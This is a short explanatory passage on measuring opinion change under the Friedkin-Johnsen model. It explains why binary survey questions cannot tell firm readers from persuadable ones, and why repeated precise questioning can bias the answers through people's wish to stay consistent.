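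Coarse questions make this worse. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) deals with the common case in which researchers see only whether an opinion is above or below some threshold. The four readers compared earlier all start at 0.30 and end up between 0.40 and 0.80 after reading mostly favourable articles. All four would say they support immigration both before and after, so a yes-or-no question would not distinguish the firmest reader from the most persuadable.

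Researchers could ask for a precise opinion after every article and average out the errors. But people who have just stated an opinion may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make them look less persuadable than they are.
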